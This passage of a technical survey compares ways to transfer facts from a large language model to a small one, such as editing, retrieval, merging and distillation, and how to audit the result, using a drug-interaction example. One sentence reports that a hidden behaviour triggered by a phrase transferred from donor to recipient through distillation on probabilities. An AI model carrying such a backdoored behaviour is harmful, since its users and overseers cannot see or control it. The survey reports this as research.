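Wu and colleagues' experiment lets us compare editing with methods that need no editing formula. The table gives their results for Llama-2 7B. The last column is for yes-or-no questions that take two steps. For example, the model is given only the new fact that a city's twin is Manila, and is asked whether the twin is the capital of the Philippines.

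| Method | New answer preferred | Same, on paraphrases | Unrelated answers kept | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the press releases | 50.25 | 49.50 | 49.95 | 56.08 |
| Retrieving the press releases | 88.50 | 57.95 | 81.93 | 56.77 |
| MEMIT, extracted triples | 22.70 | 20.75 | 86.50 | 48.14 |
| MEMIT, clean triples | 91.65 | 59.66 | 86.92 | 56.10 |
| Retrieving extracted triples, with examples | 79.30 | 66.95 | 80.97 | 60.37 |
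| Retrieving clean triples, with examples | 98.20 | 88.83 | 79.76 | 70.31 |

Retrieval looks up relevant text for each query and puts it in the prompt. The last two rows use IKE, a form of retrieval that adds worked examples of how to use a new fact and when to ignore it. With clean triples, IKE scored 29 points higher than MEMIT on paraphrases and 14 points higher on two-step questions, which resemble the step from CYP2C9 to warfarin. MEMIT left more unrelated answers unchanged. On InternLM-7B, the order on paraphrases was reversed, with MEMIT scoring 98.58 and IKE 87.30.

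Short statements also helped IKE, which changes no weights. It scored 88.83 on paraphrases when given clean triples, but 58.88 when given whole press releases. Asking the large model for single facts is therefore worth the effort even if nobody edits the small one.

**Fine-tuning on donor-written text** did badly here. Three of its scores are near 50, which suggests that 30 passes through one press release per fact damaged the model. Anand's gentler LoRA training installed 1,000 facts without any loss on MMLU, so the settings matter a great deal. The kind of text matters too. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduced new facts through stories and trained models to reason with them. Stories helped with every dataset and method tested. Over five successive batches, earlier facts faded only modestly, and MMLU scores didn't fall. This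 makes fine-tuning the better choice for connected knowledge, such as a treatment guideline, where the recipient has to combine facts and a list of triples would lose the links between them.

**A document-to-adapter hypernetwork** takes a document as input and outputs a LoRA adapter, which is meant to match the result of fine-tuning on that document without the training run. Its developers train it on many documents. For each one, they test how well the recipient answers questions with the adapter but without the document, then adjust the hypernetwork to improve the answers. After that, a new document takes only one pass through the hypernetwork. This hypernetwork converts text, while LaTen's converts donor neurons, but each works for only one recipient.

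Wu and colleagues didn't include such a hypernetwork. The most similar method in the MEMIT experiments is MEND, which turns the training gradient for a fact into a weight change. MEND took 98 seconds for 10,000 facts, while MEMIT took 7.44 hours, but MEND's performance fell sharply at 6 facts and its edits stopped having any effect before 1,000. MEND doesn't read documents, so this result may not apply to a hypernetwork that does. But it suggests using generated adapters one at a time, for instance for a long patient file that a doctor will ask about repeatedly for a day, rather than merging hundreds of them into a permanent patch.

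**Plug-in memory modules** store new facts alongside the original weights. GRACE, for example, keeps a list of hidden states, each with a replacement output and a radius. If a new hidden state falls within the radius of a stored one, the module substitutes the replacement. Otherwise, the model runs as before. If GRACE stores (0.6, 0.8) for fluconazole with a radius of 0.5, a question about terbinafine at (1, 0) is 0.89 away, so its answer doesn't change. But a rephrased question about fluconazole at (0, 1) is 0.63 away, so the module doesn't apply the replacement even though it should.

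That weakness appeared when *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared editing methods on Qwen3-VL, a model that also takes images. After 250 successive edits, the scores for two forms of fine-tuning had fallen to near zero. GRACE and a second module, WISE, had average scores that seemed stable only because they left unrelated answers unchanged. Their success on the new facts declined for both the exact questions and rephrased ones. WISE did equally badly on old and recent edits, which suggests that the stored facts interfere with each other. A memory module suits a small set of corrections for predictably worded questions, where an unwanted side effect would be worse than a missed correction.

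Retrieval is the best default for a list of drug interactions. It doesn't limit the number of facts the way editing does, a pharmacist can correct an entry in seconds, and the answer can show its source. However, it needs a longer prompt for every query and a search system that finds the right entry. Editing is more attractive when a device has no room for these, or when a few stable facts come up constantly.

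Combining retrieval with weight edits can backfire. Anand tested Qwen2.5-7B on facts that the edits hadn't changed, giving it a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document for each question. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 45.4% after 1,000 edits with MEMIT, and to 47.1% after the same number with the LoRA adapter that hadn't lowered its MMLU score. The documents were far more contradictory than a hospital's would be, but a small model that relies on retrieval has good reason to avoid weight edits.

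## Which kinds of knowledge transfer

Writing facts into a small model one at a time moves only the facts on the list. Merging, adapters and distillation could also move other things, such as a way of working through a problem, and a benchmark score doesn't show which of them arrived. It helps to separate five kinds of knowledge:

| What might cross | In the running example | What a test has to show |
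|---|---|---|
| A single fact | Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9 | The recipient answers correctly in several wordings and couldn't before |
| Linked facts | Fluconazole blocks CYP2C9, CYP2C9 clears warfarin, so warfarin builds up | It reaches the conclusion without having seen it stated |
| A procedure | Working out a new warfarin dose step by step | It solves new cases using facts it already has |
| A reasoning habit | Checking every drug on a list before answering | It skips fewer steps on unrelated tasks |
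| An answer format | Replying with a single letter | The gain disappears if the test accepts answers in any form |

The evidence for transfer is strongest for procedures and answer format. Distillation clearly transfers procedures, and the transfer of answer format may explain much of the gain from merging. The evidence is weakest for single facts transferred as weights.

### Small gains in reasoning

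In *Understanding Knowledge Transfer Mechanism in Heterogeneous MLLM Fusion* (July 2026), Hou, Fan and colleagues sorted the gains from merging by ability. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text. Their method, Cross-Scale Directional Parameter Injection, refines Intersection-Merge. It keeps whole attention heads, chosen at even intervals, when it cuts the donor down to size, and it then moves only selected weights of the recipient towards the result:

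$$\theta=\theta_S+\alpha\,M\odot\big(T(\theta_L)-\theta_S\big)$$

Here α is the injection ratio, and the mask *M* has ones where weights may change and zeros elsewhere. By default, only the weight matrices change, not the token embeddings, output matrix or normalisation weights.

The table shows the results for a 32B donor and a 4B recipient. High-level reasoning covers five tests, mostly of visual maths and puzzles. General reasoning covers college-level questions and questions about videos, and perception covers five tests of skills such as reading charts. Each ratio produces one model, which was evaluated on all twelve tests.

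| Donor's share | High-level reasoning | General reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (score) | 32.22 | 51.59 | 75.12 |
| 1% | +0.32 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| 2% | +1.88 | +0.86 | −0.16 |
| 4% | +1.22 | +0.63 | −1.47 |
| 6% | −0.22 | −0.42 | −2.59 |
| 8% | −0.72 | −1.85 | −6.18 |
| Whole donor (score) | 39.70 | 62.59 | 79.21 |

At 2%, the recipient closes a quarter of the gap in high-level reasoning and 8% of the gap in general reasoning.

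Hou and colleagues explain the pattern as a linear benefit minus a quadratic penalty. They expand the loss $L_c$ for an ability *c* around the recipient's weights, with Δ as the full step towards the donor's slice:

$$\text{Gain}_c\approx\alpha A_c-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}I_c,\qquad A_c=-\nabla L_c\cdot\Delta,\qquad I_c=\Delta^\top H_c\,\Delta$$

$A_c$ measures how fast the loss starts to fall as the weights move towards the donor. $I_c$ measures the curvature of the loss, using its matrix of second derivatives, $H_c$. Doubling $\alpha$ doubles the benefit from the slope and quadruples the penalty from the curvature. If $A_c$ and $I_c$ are both positive, the gain peaks at $\alpha=A_c/I_c$ and disappears at twice that value. $A_c$ differs between abilities, so the same step can help reasoning and do nothing for perception.

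The perception scores fit this formula well. If perception gets no benefit and the penalty is set from the loss of 1.47 points at 4%, the formula predicts losses of 0.37 at 2%, 3.31 at 6% and 5.88 at 8%, close to the measured values. High-level reasoning fits less well. With $A_c$ and $I_c$ set from the gains at 2% and 4%, the formula predicts a loss of 7.7 points at 8%, but the measured loss is 0.72. The formula also doesn't show what the donor supplied, because $A_c$ is positive whether the step improves the recipient's logic or only the form of its answers.

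The pattern is less clear in the other model pairs. At 2%, the 8B donor raised the 2B recipient's high-level reasoning by 1.70 points, but the gain was only 0.30 from 4B to 2B and 0.27 from 32B to 8B. In the 32B-to-8B pair, general reasoning improved more, by 1.41 points.

Part of the 2B model's gain seems to come from answer format. On VisuLogic, a multiple-choice test of visual logic, its score rose from 16.70 to 26.20 with a 4% share of the 8B donor. That only brought it to the level of guessing among four options, and all the larger models also scored about that, between 24.80 and 27.00. Without VisuLogic, the merged model's high-level average at 4% is below the unmodified model's. The 32B-to-4B result doesn't have this problem, because its VisuLogic score fell slightly and nearly half of its gain came from a maths test, MATH-Vision, where the score rose from 19.41 to 23.81.

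Random noise did not reproduce the gain in the one model pair where Hou and colleagues tested it. The 2B model averaged 24.02 on high-level reasoning across five random changes to its matrices, compared with 24.96 unmodified and 26.66 with 2% of the 8B donor mixed in. But the noise changed the weights by 4.6% of their size, while mixing in 2% of an unrelated slice of equal size would change them by about 2.8%, so the noise could do more damage.

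The gain doesn't seem to come from the normalisation weights either. With the best ratio chosen for each benchmark, high-level reasoning improved by an average of 2.26 points when the merge left these weights fixed and 1.30 points when it included them. This counts against the idea that merging helps mainly by rescaling the hidden coordinates.

None of the twelve benchmarks tests isolated facts. The closest is MMMU, whose college-level questions require subject knowledge. At 2%, the 4B model gained 0.33 points on it and was still 9.67 points behind its donor. Activation-Prune-Merge produced a similarly small gain of 0.6 points on MMLU.

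A group at Southeast University claims to transfer more general knowledge. In *Breaking the Scale Barrier*, Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat a model's stacked weight matrices like an image, keep the part that varies slowly, and use it to initialise a model of another size. They say this part holds "foundational, task-agnostic knowledge". *A Unified Framework for Knowledge Transfer in Bidirectional Model Scaling* (2026), by the same group, does this with wavelets. The language experiments mainly measured how much training compute was saved compared with starting from random weights, and the saving averaged 40.5% in the first paper. The new models still had to be trained, and any facts they learned could have come from that training.

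Facts are unlikely to be stored in the slowly varying part of the weights, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If four neurons have weights of 1, 1, 3 and 3, averaging neighbours gives 1 and 3. Reordering the neurons to 1, 3, 1 and 3 leaves the model's answers unchanged, but the averages become 2 and 2. The method probably transfers a good starting point for training.

### New facts taught only to the donor

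*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses invented facts and skills to study the two separately. The facts are 25 lookup tables of random digits. Each table gives a digit for every pair of digits, and a question applies one table to two four-digit numbers, which takes four lookups. Because the entries are random, a model can't use reasoning to work out one it hasn't learned.

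The skill is combining lookups. In a chain, each step uses the result just before it. In a tree, the model works out separate branches and joins them later, so it has to go back to an earlier result. The experiment works like this:

1. Train a starting model on 20 tables and on chains. It can't yet answer questions about the other five tables or solve trees.
2. Make donors from copies of this model. One learns the five missing tables. Another learns trees, using only the 20 familiar tables.
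3. Distil each donor into a fresh copy of the starting model. The recipient writes its own answers and, at every token, learns from the donor's probabilities. This is on-policy distillation.
4. Test the recipient on the missing tables, and on tree shapes that neither model saw in training.

The table gives averages over four models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. The control is a donor that learned nothing extra.

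| What the donor learned | Test | Recipient's score | With the control donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Unseen tree shapes | 79.10% | 0.72% |
| Five tables | One question about a new table | 13.12% | 0.03% |
| Five tables | A chain of new tables | 0.54% | – |

This is the strongest evidence that a procedure can transfer from one model to another. The recipient solved trees whose shapes were new to both models, so it can't have memorised the solutions.

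The title overstates how badly facts transfer, though. An answer counts only if all four digits are right. If errors in the digits are independent, a recipient that has learned 60% of the entries scores 0.6⁴, or 13%. In one failed answer that Tang and Yang print, the recipient wrote 0135 instead of 8135. Some of the new entries probably did transfer, but too few for the recipient to answer reliably.

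Imperfect recall affects linked facts most, because errors multiply. A model that recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time completes a two-step chain, such as fluconazole to CYP2C9 to warfarin, 81% of the time, and a seven-step chain 48% of the time. Recalling all the facts isn't sufficient either. One recipient model recalled every table it needed but still failed a tree, because it worked from left to right and ignored the branches.

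The same contrast appeared with real questions. Tang and Yang taught one copy of Qwen3-4B, the donor, the answers to 809 questions about events in 2026, and it then scored 84.55% on them. The recipient practised on the same questions under this donor, but its score fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. A second donor, trained on competition maths, raised the recipient's score on 201 new problems from 17.41% to 23.88%, a gain of 13 correct answers. The facts donor also produced a gain of four correct answers on these problems, so some of the maths donor's gain may be due to chance.

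The donor and recipient models always had the same size and starting weights, which makes transfer easier than between a large model and a small one. The experiment also tested only distillation, so it provides no direct evidence about merging or converted adapters.

### Why a half-known fact is easier to teach

Much of the failure came from the training objective. Tang and Yang first used reverse KL divergence, which weights each disagreement between the models by the recipient's own probabilities. Forward KL weights it by the donor's. If *q* is the donor's distribution and *p* the recipient's, the slopes of the two losses with respect to the score of token *i* are

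$$\text{forward: } p_i-q_i,\qquad \text{reverse: } p_i\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)$$

The factor $p_i$ in front of the reverse slope causes the trouble. Suppose the only two candidates are CYP2C9 and CYP2D6, and the donor gives CYP2C9 a probability of 90%. Training then pushes its score up with this strength:

| Recipient's probability for CYP2C9 | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
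|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Reverse KL gives a training signal over forty times as strong for a fact the small model has already partly learned as for one it hasn't learned. Prior learning makes little difference to the signal under forward KL.

The experimental results support this. With forward KL, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions about new tables rose from 10.95% to 54.10%, and Gemma-2-2B's rose from 32.95% to 94.10%. Whether the training text came from the donor or the recipient made almost no difference. A mixed objective called ToDi did best in Qwen3-4B, with 64.3% on new tables and 86.4% on new trees. Anyone who uses distillation to install domain facts should therefore check which objective the software uses. Tang and Yang didn't report forward KL results for the questions about 2026, so its advantage on real facts is untested here.

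Transfer also depends on how much of the donor's output the recipient sees. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compared training on a donor's sampled text with training on its probabilities. A hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase hardly transferred through sampled text, but it often transferred through probabilities. A rare fact is similar, since the donor reveals it only when the text is about that subject. By contrast, behaviour associated with a benchmark transferred even when the donor's text consisted of number sequences, so a recipient's benchmark behaviour can change without training on any relevant facts.

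### Room for a million facts

A small model might fail to learn a domain because it has no capacity left to store it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models from scratch on invented biographies and counting the bits of information the models stored. One bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question, so identifying one of 64 equally likely enzymes takes six bits. A biography with six attributes contained 47.6 bits, or about eight per attribute.

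Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) later estimated 3.5 to 3.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's models with no feed-forward layers also reached about 2 bits after 1,000 presentations. Attention layers can therefore store facts too, which is another reason copying only feed-forward neurons may miss some.

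Suppose a domain has one million facts and the recipient has 3 billion parameters. At 50 bits per fact, the facts take up 50 million bits. Fifty bits is more than one of those whole biographies takes, which leaves plenty of room for unusual names.

| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed | Share of the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 presentations | 2 | 25 million | 0.8% |
| 100 presentations | 1 | 50 million | 1.7% |
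| Weights compressed to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 71 million | 2.4% |
| 100 presentations, with seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 1 billion | 33% |

Space is a limit only in the last row. In the other rows, the new facts would displace only 1% or 2% of what the recipient holds, even if it were already full. A rank-16 adapter on every feed-forward matrix of Llama-2 7B has about 23 million parameters, almost enough for the million facts at 2 bits per parameter, though that rate comes from whole models trained from scratch and may not hold for adapters. Lack of space also can't explain why weight editing breaks down after a few thousand facts.

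The junk row shows a more practical danger. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when useful facts were presented 100 times each, mixing in seven times as much junk text cut storage of those facts by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2, and presenting each fact 1,000 times instead reduced it to 1.3. But at 20 tokens per fact, presenting a million facts 1,000 times each takes 20 billion tokens.

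Small models know fewer rare facts than large ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models on about 1,300 questions graded by obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to the score, which suggests a gap of about 16 points between a 3B model and a 32B one. Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. This would explain why procedures transfer more easily than facts, since better training can fit more skill into the same weights but can't derive an arbitrary fact.

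Li's selection of questions favours this result. He dropped any question that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, which strengthens the link with model size. The result also doesn't contradict the capacity estimate, because an ordinary small model uses its capacity for knowledge from the whole web, whereas a patch can reserve a small part of that capacity for one domain.

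### Stored facts that are hard to reach

A stored fact is useful only if the model can recall it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as stored if the model can supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. It counts as known only if the model also answers four questions about it without the passage, two in each direction. The model must answer each question correctly in a majority of eight attempts.

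The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall a quarter to a third of them. Gemma3 1B had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27B version. Most of the facts that a recipient of about 1B parameters can't recall are therefore not stored in it, and a patch has to add them. As recipients get larger, a patch has to do more to make stored facts accessible.

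Facts that appear rarely are harder for a model to recall, even when it has stored them. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and directly recalled 84.6% of those. For the least visited pages, it had stored 94.5% of the facts and directly recalled 63.3% of those. Varied wording during training makes stored facts easier to access. Allen-Zhu and Li cite their earlier finding that models can memorise facts word for word from a single phrasing and still be able to use almost none of them elsewhere. A training set for a patch should therefore state each fact in many ways.

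The direction in which a fact is stated also matters. In 2024, Berglund and colleagues documented the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't get from B back to A. A recipient that completes "fluconazole inhibits" with "CYP2C9" may fail to name fluconazole when asked which drugs inhibit CYP2C9. The problem has shrunk in large models but not disappeared. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse.

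Calderon and colleagues think the link exists in both directions and only recall fails, because reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. A simpler explanation is that when "fluconazole" is among the options, the model can retrieve what fluconazole inhibits and check whether it is CYP2C9, using only the original direction. For the same reason, multiple-choice exams such as MMLU could fail to reveal that a model has learned a fact in only one direction.

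Some relations may also transfer more easily than others. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez et al., 2023) found that for some relations, a single linear map can recover the object from the subject's hidden state. If one map works for every subject, a recipient that already has the map for "inhibits" would need only the missing information added to its hidden state for fluconazole. For a relation with no such map, the recipient might also need new processing. This is an inference from how the models seem to work, and it needs testing for each relation.

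Calderon and colleagues cite Gekhman and colleagues (2024) for the possibility that adding new knowledge after pretraining makes a model less able to use what it already knows. This is another reason to leave out facts that the small model can already recall.

### Adding a fact or bringing it out

A patch can raise a factual score by adding facts or by eliciting facts that the recipient had already stored. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for the correct answers they occasionally gave, which made recall reliable without supplying new information. This works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer already. Letting a model reason before it answers has a similar effect. In models built to reason this way, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most a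 fifth of those that weren't stored.

A rise in MMLU after a merge could come entirely from eliciting. Invented facts would settle the matter, because the recipient can't have stored them. For a patch made from weights, the test could run like this:

1. Invent 1,000 drugs and assign each one an enzyme at random from a list of 100, so that guessing scores 1%.
2. Train one copy of the large donor on these facts in varied wordings. Train a second copy on the same drugs with the enzymes reassigned at random.
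3. Build a patch from each copy in exactly the same way, and install each in a fresh copy of the recipient.
4. Ask both recipients about the drugs in new wordings and in both directions.
5. Ask them also about real facts that the unpatched recipient gets right in only a few of 32 attempts.

If each recipient gives the answers its own donor learned, the patch adds facts. If the real facts improve equally with both donors and the invented ones stay at 1%, the patch only draws out facts the recipient already knew. Both donors have seen the same names and the same kind of sentence, so format and familiarity can't explain a difference between the recipients.

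The invented facts must stay out of any data used to fit the patch. Seeking, LaTen and SemAlign all train on questions with answers, and a recipient that saw the invented answers there could learn them without the donor's weights. Plain averaging doesn't have this problem, but it would probably fail the test, because giving the donor a 5% share leaves a copied neuron with at most 1/400 of its original effect.

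## How to verify a patch

The invented-drug experiment can show that a method adds facts. A hospital that installs a real patch needs to know which facts reached its own model, whether they are true, and what else changed. Finding out takes five steps:

1. Check the donor's claims against outside sources.
2. Record what the recipient answers before the patch.
3. Ask for each fact directly, in other words, in reverse, in free text and through its consequences.
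4. Test neighbouring facts and general ability.
5. Compare the patched recipient with controls.

The table illustrates all five with the fluconazole fact, using imagined results. In every row, the patched recipient completes "fluconazole inhibits" with "CYP2C9", so the patch would pass a direct question each time.

| Test | A pass | A failure that the direct question misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside source | The donor calls fluconazole a moderate inhibitor of CYP2C9, as the FDA does | The donor calls it a strong inhibitor |
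| Earlier answers | The unpatched recipient said "CYP2D6" | The unpatched recipient already said "CYP2C9" |
| Paraphrase | "Which enzyme does fluconazole block?" gets "CYP2C9" | The same question gets "CYP2D6" |
| Reverse | A list of CYP2C9 inhibitors includes fluconazole | The list leaves it out |
| Free text | A paragraph about the drug names CYP2C9 and stays consistent | The paragraph names CYP2C9, then withdraws it |
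| Consequence | The recipient expects warfarin to build up | It expects warfarin to clear faster |
| Other correct answers | Fluconazole still inhibits CYP2C19 and CYP3A | Only CYP2C9 is left |
| Neighbour | Terbinafine still inhibits CYP2D6 | Terbinafine now inhibits CYP2C9 |
| General ability | The MMLU score stays the same | It falls to chance |
| Control | A contract-law patch leaves the old answer, "CYP2D6" | The contract-law patch also produces "CYP2C9" |

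### Checking the donor's claims

A patch that copies the donor model perfectly also copies its mistakes, so the answer key has to be an outside source such as the FDA's table. The check should cover every part of a claim, including the strength of the effect, because strong and moderate effects can lead to different clinical decisions.

Suppose the donor supplies 1,000 facts and is right about 92% of them, and the installation works for 90%. If the success of an installation doesn't depend on whether the fact is true, the numbers come out like this:

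| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the donor | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Installed | 828 | 72 | 900 |
| Not installed | 92 | 8 | 100 |

This patch scores 90% on a test that uses the donor's answers as its key. Judged against an outside source, 828 of the claims it installed are correct and 72 are false, an error rate of 8%. A better installation method would install slightly more false claims, up to 80 at a write rate of 100%. Checking the claims before installation reduces that number. If the check catches nine in ten of the false claims, eight stay on the list and about seven reach the recipient.

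The figure of 72 assumes that whether a claim installs is independent of whether it is true. The 100 failed installations could include all 80 false claims or none of them, so the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 80. False claims may be harder to install when they contradict what the recipient learned in its own training. Or both models may have learned the same error from similar text, so the recipient already had it before the patch.

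### Recording what the recipient already knew

A score after patching is hard to interpret without the score before it. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on facts from ZsRE, a set of short factual questions. (Xiaojie Gu's group did not develop SemAlign.) RLEdit and UltraEdit are newer editing methods.

| Model | Teacher forcing | Exact answer, written freely | Judged by another model |
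|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.74 | 18.10 | 34.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.16 | 78.00 | 84.40 |
| RLEdit | 93.60 | 72.50 | 58.90 |
| UltraEdit | 89.88 | 58.50 | 56.60 |

In teacher forcing, the most lenient measure, the tester feeds the model the correct answer piece by piece and checks at each point whether it predicts the next piece. The unedited model already got almost half the maximum score on this measure.

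Teacher forcing gives credit for wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is "CYP2C9", which the tokenizer splits into "CYP", "2", "C" and "9", but the recipient would answer "CYP2D6" on its own. It predicts "CYP" and "2" correctly and gets the third token wrong. The tester then supplies the "C", and after "CYP2C" the recipient may well predict "9", which would bring its score to 75%.

The record should contain the unpatched recipient's written answers, over several attempts, to every question in the later tests. Only facts the recipient never got right can show that the patch added something. The record is also needed to measure losses. For example, if the recipient was right about 16 of the 80 facts that the donor gets wrong, a patch with a 90% write rate will replace about 14 correct answers with false ones.

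### Letting the recipient answer in its own words

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the reported success of model editing remains in ordinary question answering. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three existing collections. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered wrongly before editing, which left 12,715 for Llama-2 7B Chat. They tested six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, editing one answer at a time into a fresh copy of the model.

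On average, 95.6% of the edits succeeded under the scoring that editing papers normally use, but only 38.9% did when the models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The often-quoted 38.5% is for Llama-2 alone. The new questions explain little of this drop, since the same change in scoring lowered the average from 95.6% to 43.8% on the older ZsRE questions and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

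Yang and colleagues then changed the scoring one step at a time, testing Llama 3 8B on 3,000 of their questions. They asked the question used in the edit either on its own or with task instructions in front of it.

| Scoring | ROME, bare question | ROME, with instructions | MEMIT, bare question | MEMIT, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, counting matching tokens | 98.5 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 90.7 |
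| The model writes, and the tester cuts the answer at the correct length | 96.7 | 85.1 | 92.9 | 78.6 |
| The same, but a judge decides | 95.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 70.4 |
| The model also decides when to stop | 47.8 | 55.6 | 46.1 | 52.9 |

The largest drop is in the last row, although the paper's abstract emphasizes teacher forcing. Many edited models gave the right answer and then kept generating text. Some kept repeating the answer, and one wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". A low score under free generation therefore doesn't always mean the fact is missing. A recipient that writes "CYP2C9" and then something false about it has also failed, but it needs a different repair from one that never learned the fact. An audit should therefore count the two failures separately.

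The results were much worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another in the same model. A form of fine-tuning still succeeded on 40.5% of the facts, but the other five methods averaged about 2.8%. (The paper's text gives their average as 9.3%, but that figure includes the fine-tuning.) MEMIT did better when it wrote all 1,000 facts in one batch, though even then no method reached 30%. Not all weight editing fails this badly. AlphaEdit, which Yang and colleagues did not test, scored 84.40 in the table further up, where the judge used a prompt taken from their study.

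*CrispEdit* (2026), which proposes a new editing method, accepts the criticism that teacher forcing reveals both the content and the length of the answer. It reports its main results under Yang and colleagues' protocol and moves the teacher-forced scores to an appendix. Gu and colleagues object to the use of a judge. The target answers usually have fewer than five tokens, while the judge may have to read up to 512 tokens of output, which they say biases the result. They also object that a judge evaluates only surface text.

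Gu and colleagues instead use a multiple-choice question that offers the old answer, the new answer and "uncertain". All three editing methods did much worse on it than their ordinary scores would suggest, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the edits changed the models' answers without changing the stored knowledge. The evidence doesn't establish this, because listing the old answer cues the model to recall it, so a model may fail only because the old association still competes with the new one. A patch that fills a gap has less to compete with than an edit that overwrites something, so it could do better on such a question. The question is still a useful test for facts that a patch is meant to correct.

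An automatic scorer that only searches for the right word can also misgrade free text. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) has a judge grade answers from 0 to 5, and its example of a 0 is an answer that first gives the new fact, then takes it back and continues from the old one. A search for "CYP2C9" would count such an answer as a success. *CRANE* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model that handles images and reasons before it answers. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect under teacher forcing, but when it reasoned freely, its reasoning mentioned the new fact and explicitly rejected it. *CRANE* counts an edit as successful only if the answer is right and the written reasoning relies on the new fact.

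### Negated, reversed and translated questions

An edited model may give the new answer whenever the subject's name appears, regardless of the rest of the sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* by adding "not" to prompts. They used nine methods to install 2,000 facts from each of four datasets in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not give that answer when the prompt ends in "is not".

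After being edited with MEMIT, Llama 3 gave the new answer on 98.2% of the plain CounterFact prompts, but also on 69.4% of the negated ones, where that answer is wrong. A small model with this fault would complete "fluconazole does not inhibit" with "CYP2C9", an enzyme that fluconazole does inhibit.

Liu and colleagues' results on the Wiki-CounterFact dataset contradict their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. MEMIT scored 77.5% on plain prompts but gave the new answer on only 6.2% of the negated ones, and the other eight methods did so on 4.2% to 8.2%. The main results also omit the unedited model's answers to the negated prompts. It is therefore hard to say how much of the problem comes from the edits, because a model may handle "not" badly to begin with.

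They also turned each fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true. For Qwen2.5 edited with MEMIT on CounterFact, accuracy fell from 93.4% on the plain prompts to 37.3%. Every statement was true according to the edit, so a model could score 100% by always answering "true" or zero by always answering "false". A fair test also needs false statements, such as "terbinafine inhibits CYP2C9".

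Reversed questions shouldn't name the drug, or the recipient can answer from the forward association. "Which antifungals inhibit CYP2C9?" has several correct answers, so the tester should ask for a list and check whether it includes fluconazole.

If the clinic works in more than one language, the test needs to cover each of them. When Verma and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B, edits written in English succeeded on 96.99% of CounterFact questions in English and 89.61% in German, but only 57.86% in Chinese and 54.08% in Urdu.

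Building a patch from documents adds another step at which facts can be lost. DocTER, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues' document experiment described earlier, has 2,000 test cases for whether the model learned the fact, 2,000 for locality, 583 for reasoning and 1,000 for transfer between English and Chinese. The researchers reviewed every document by hand and discarded those that didn't contain the intended fact, so gaps in the documents can't explain the failures. Anyone who builds a patch from drug leaflets should therefore compare the recipient's answers with the leaflets, not with the triples a program extracted from them.

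### Testing the consequences

If fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, other things follow, and a recipient that has learned the fact should get them right. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark for such consequences, RippleEdits. It has six kinds of question, which are easy to translate into the running example:

| Kind of question | Fluconazole version |
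|---|---|
| Logical consequence | The inhibitors of CYP2C9 include fluconazole |
| Combination with a fact about the object | Fluconazole slows the breakdown of warfarin |
| Combination with a fact about another subject | A patient's prescription is for fluconazole, so the prescribed drug inhibits CYP2C9 |
| Another name for the subject | Diflucan, a brand of fluconazole, inhibits CYP2C9 |
| Other correct objects | Fluconazole still inhibits CYP2C19 and CYP3A |
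| Other relations | Fluconazole is still an antifungal |

RippleEdits takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database. Its statistics list 4,000 edits (the abstract gives 5,000), averaging roughly 19 to 27 questions each. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. Even under these favourable conditions, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts.

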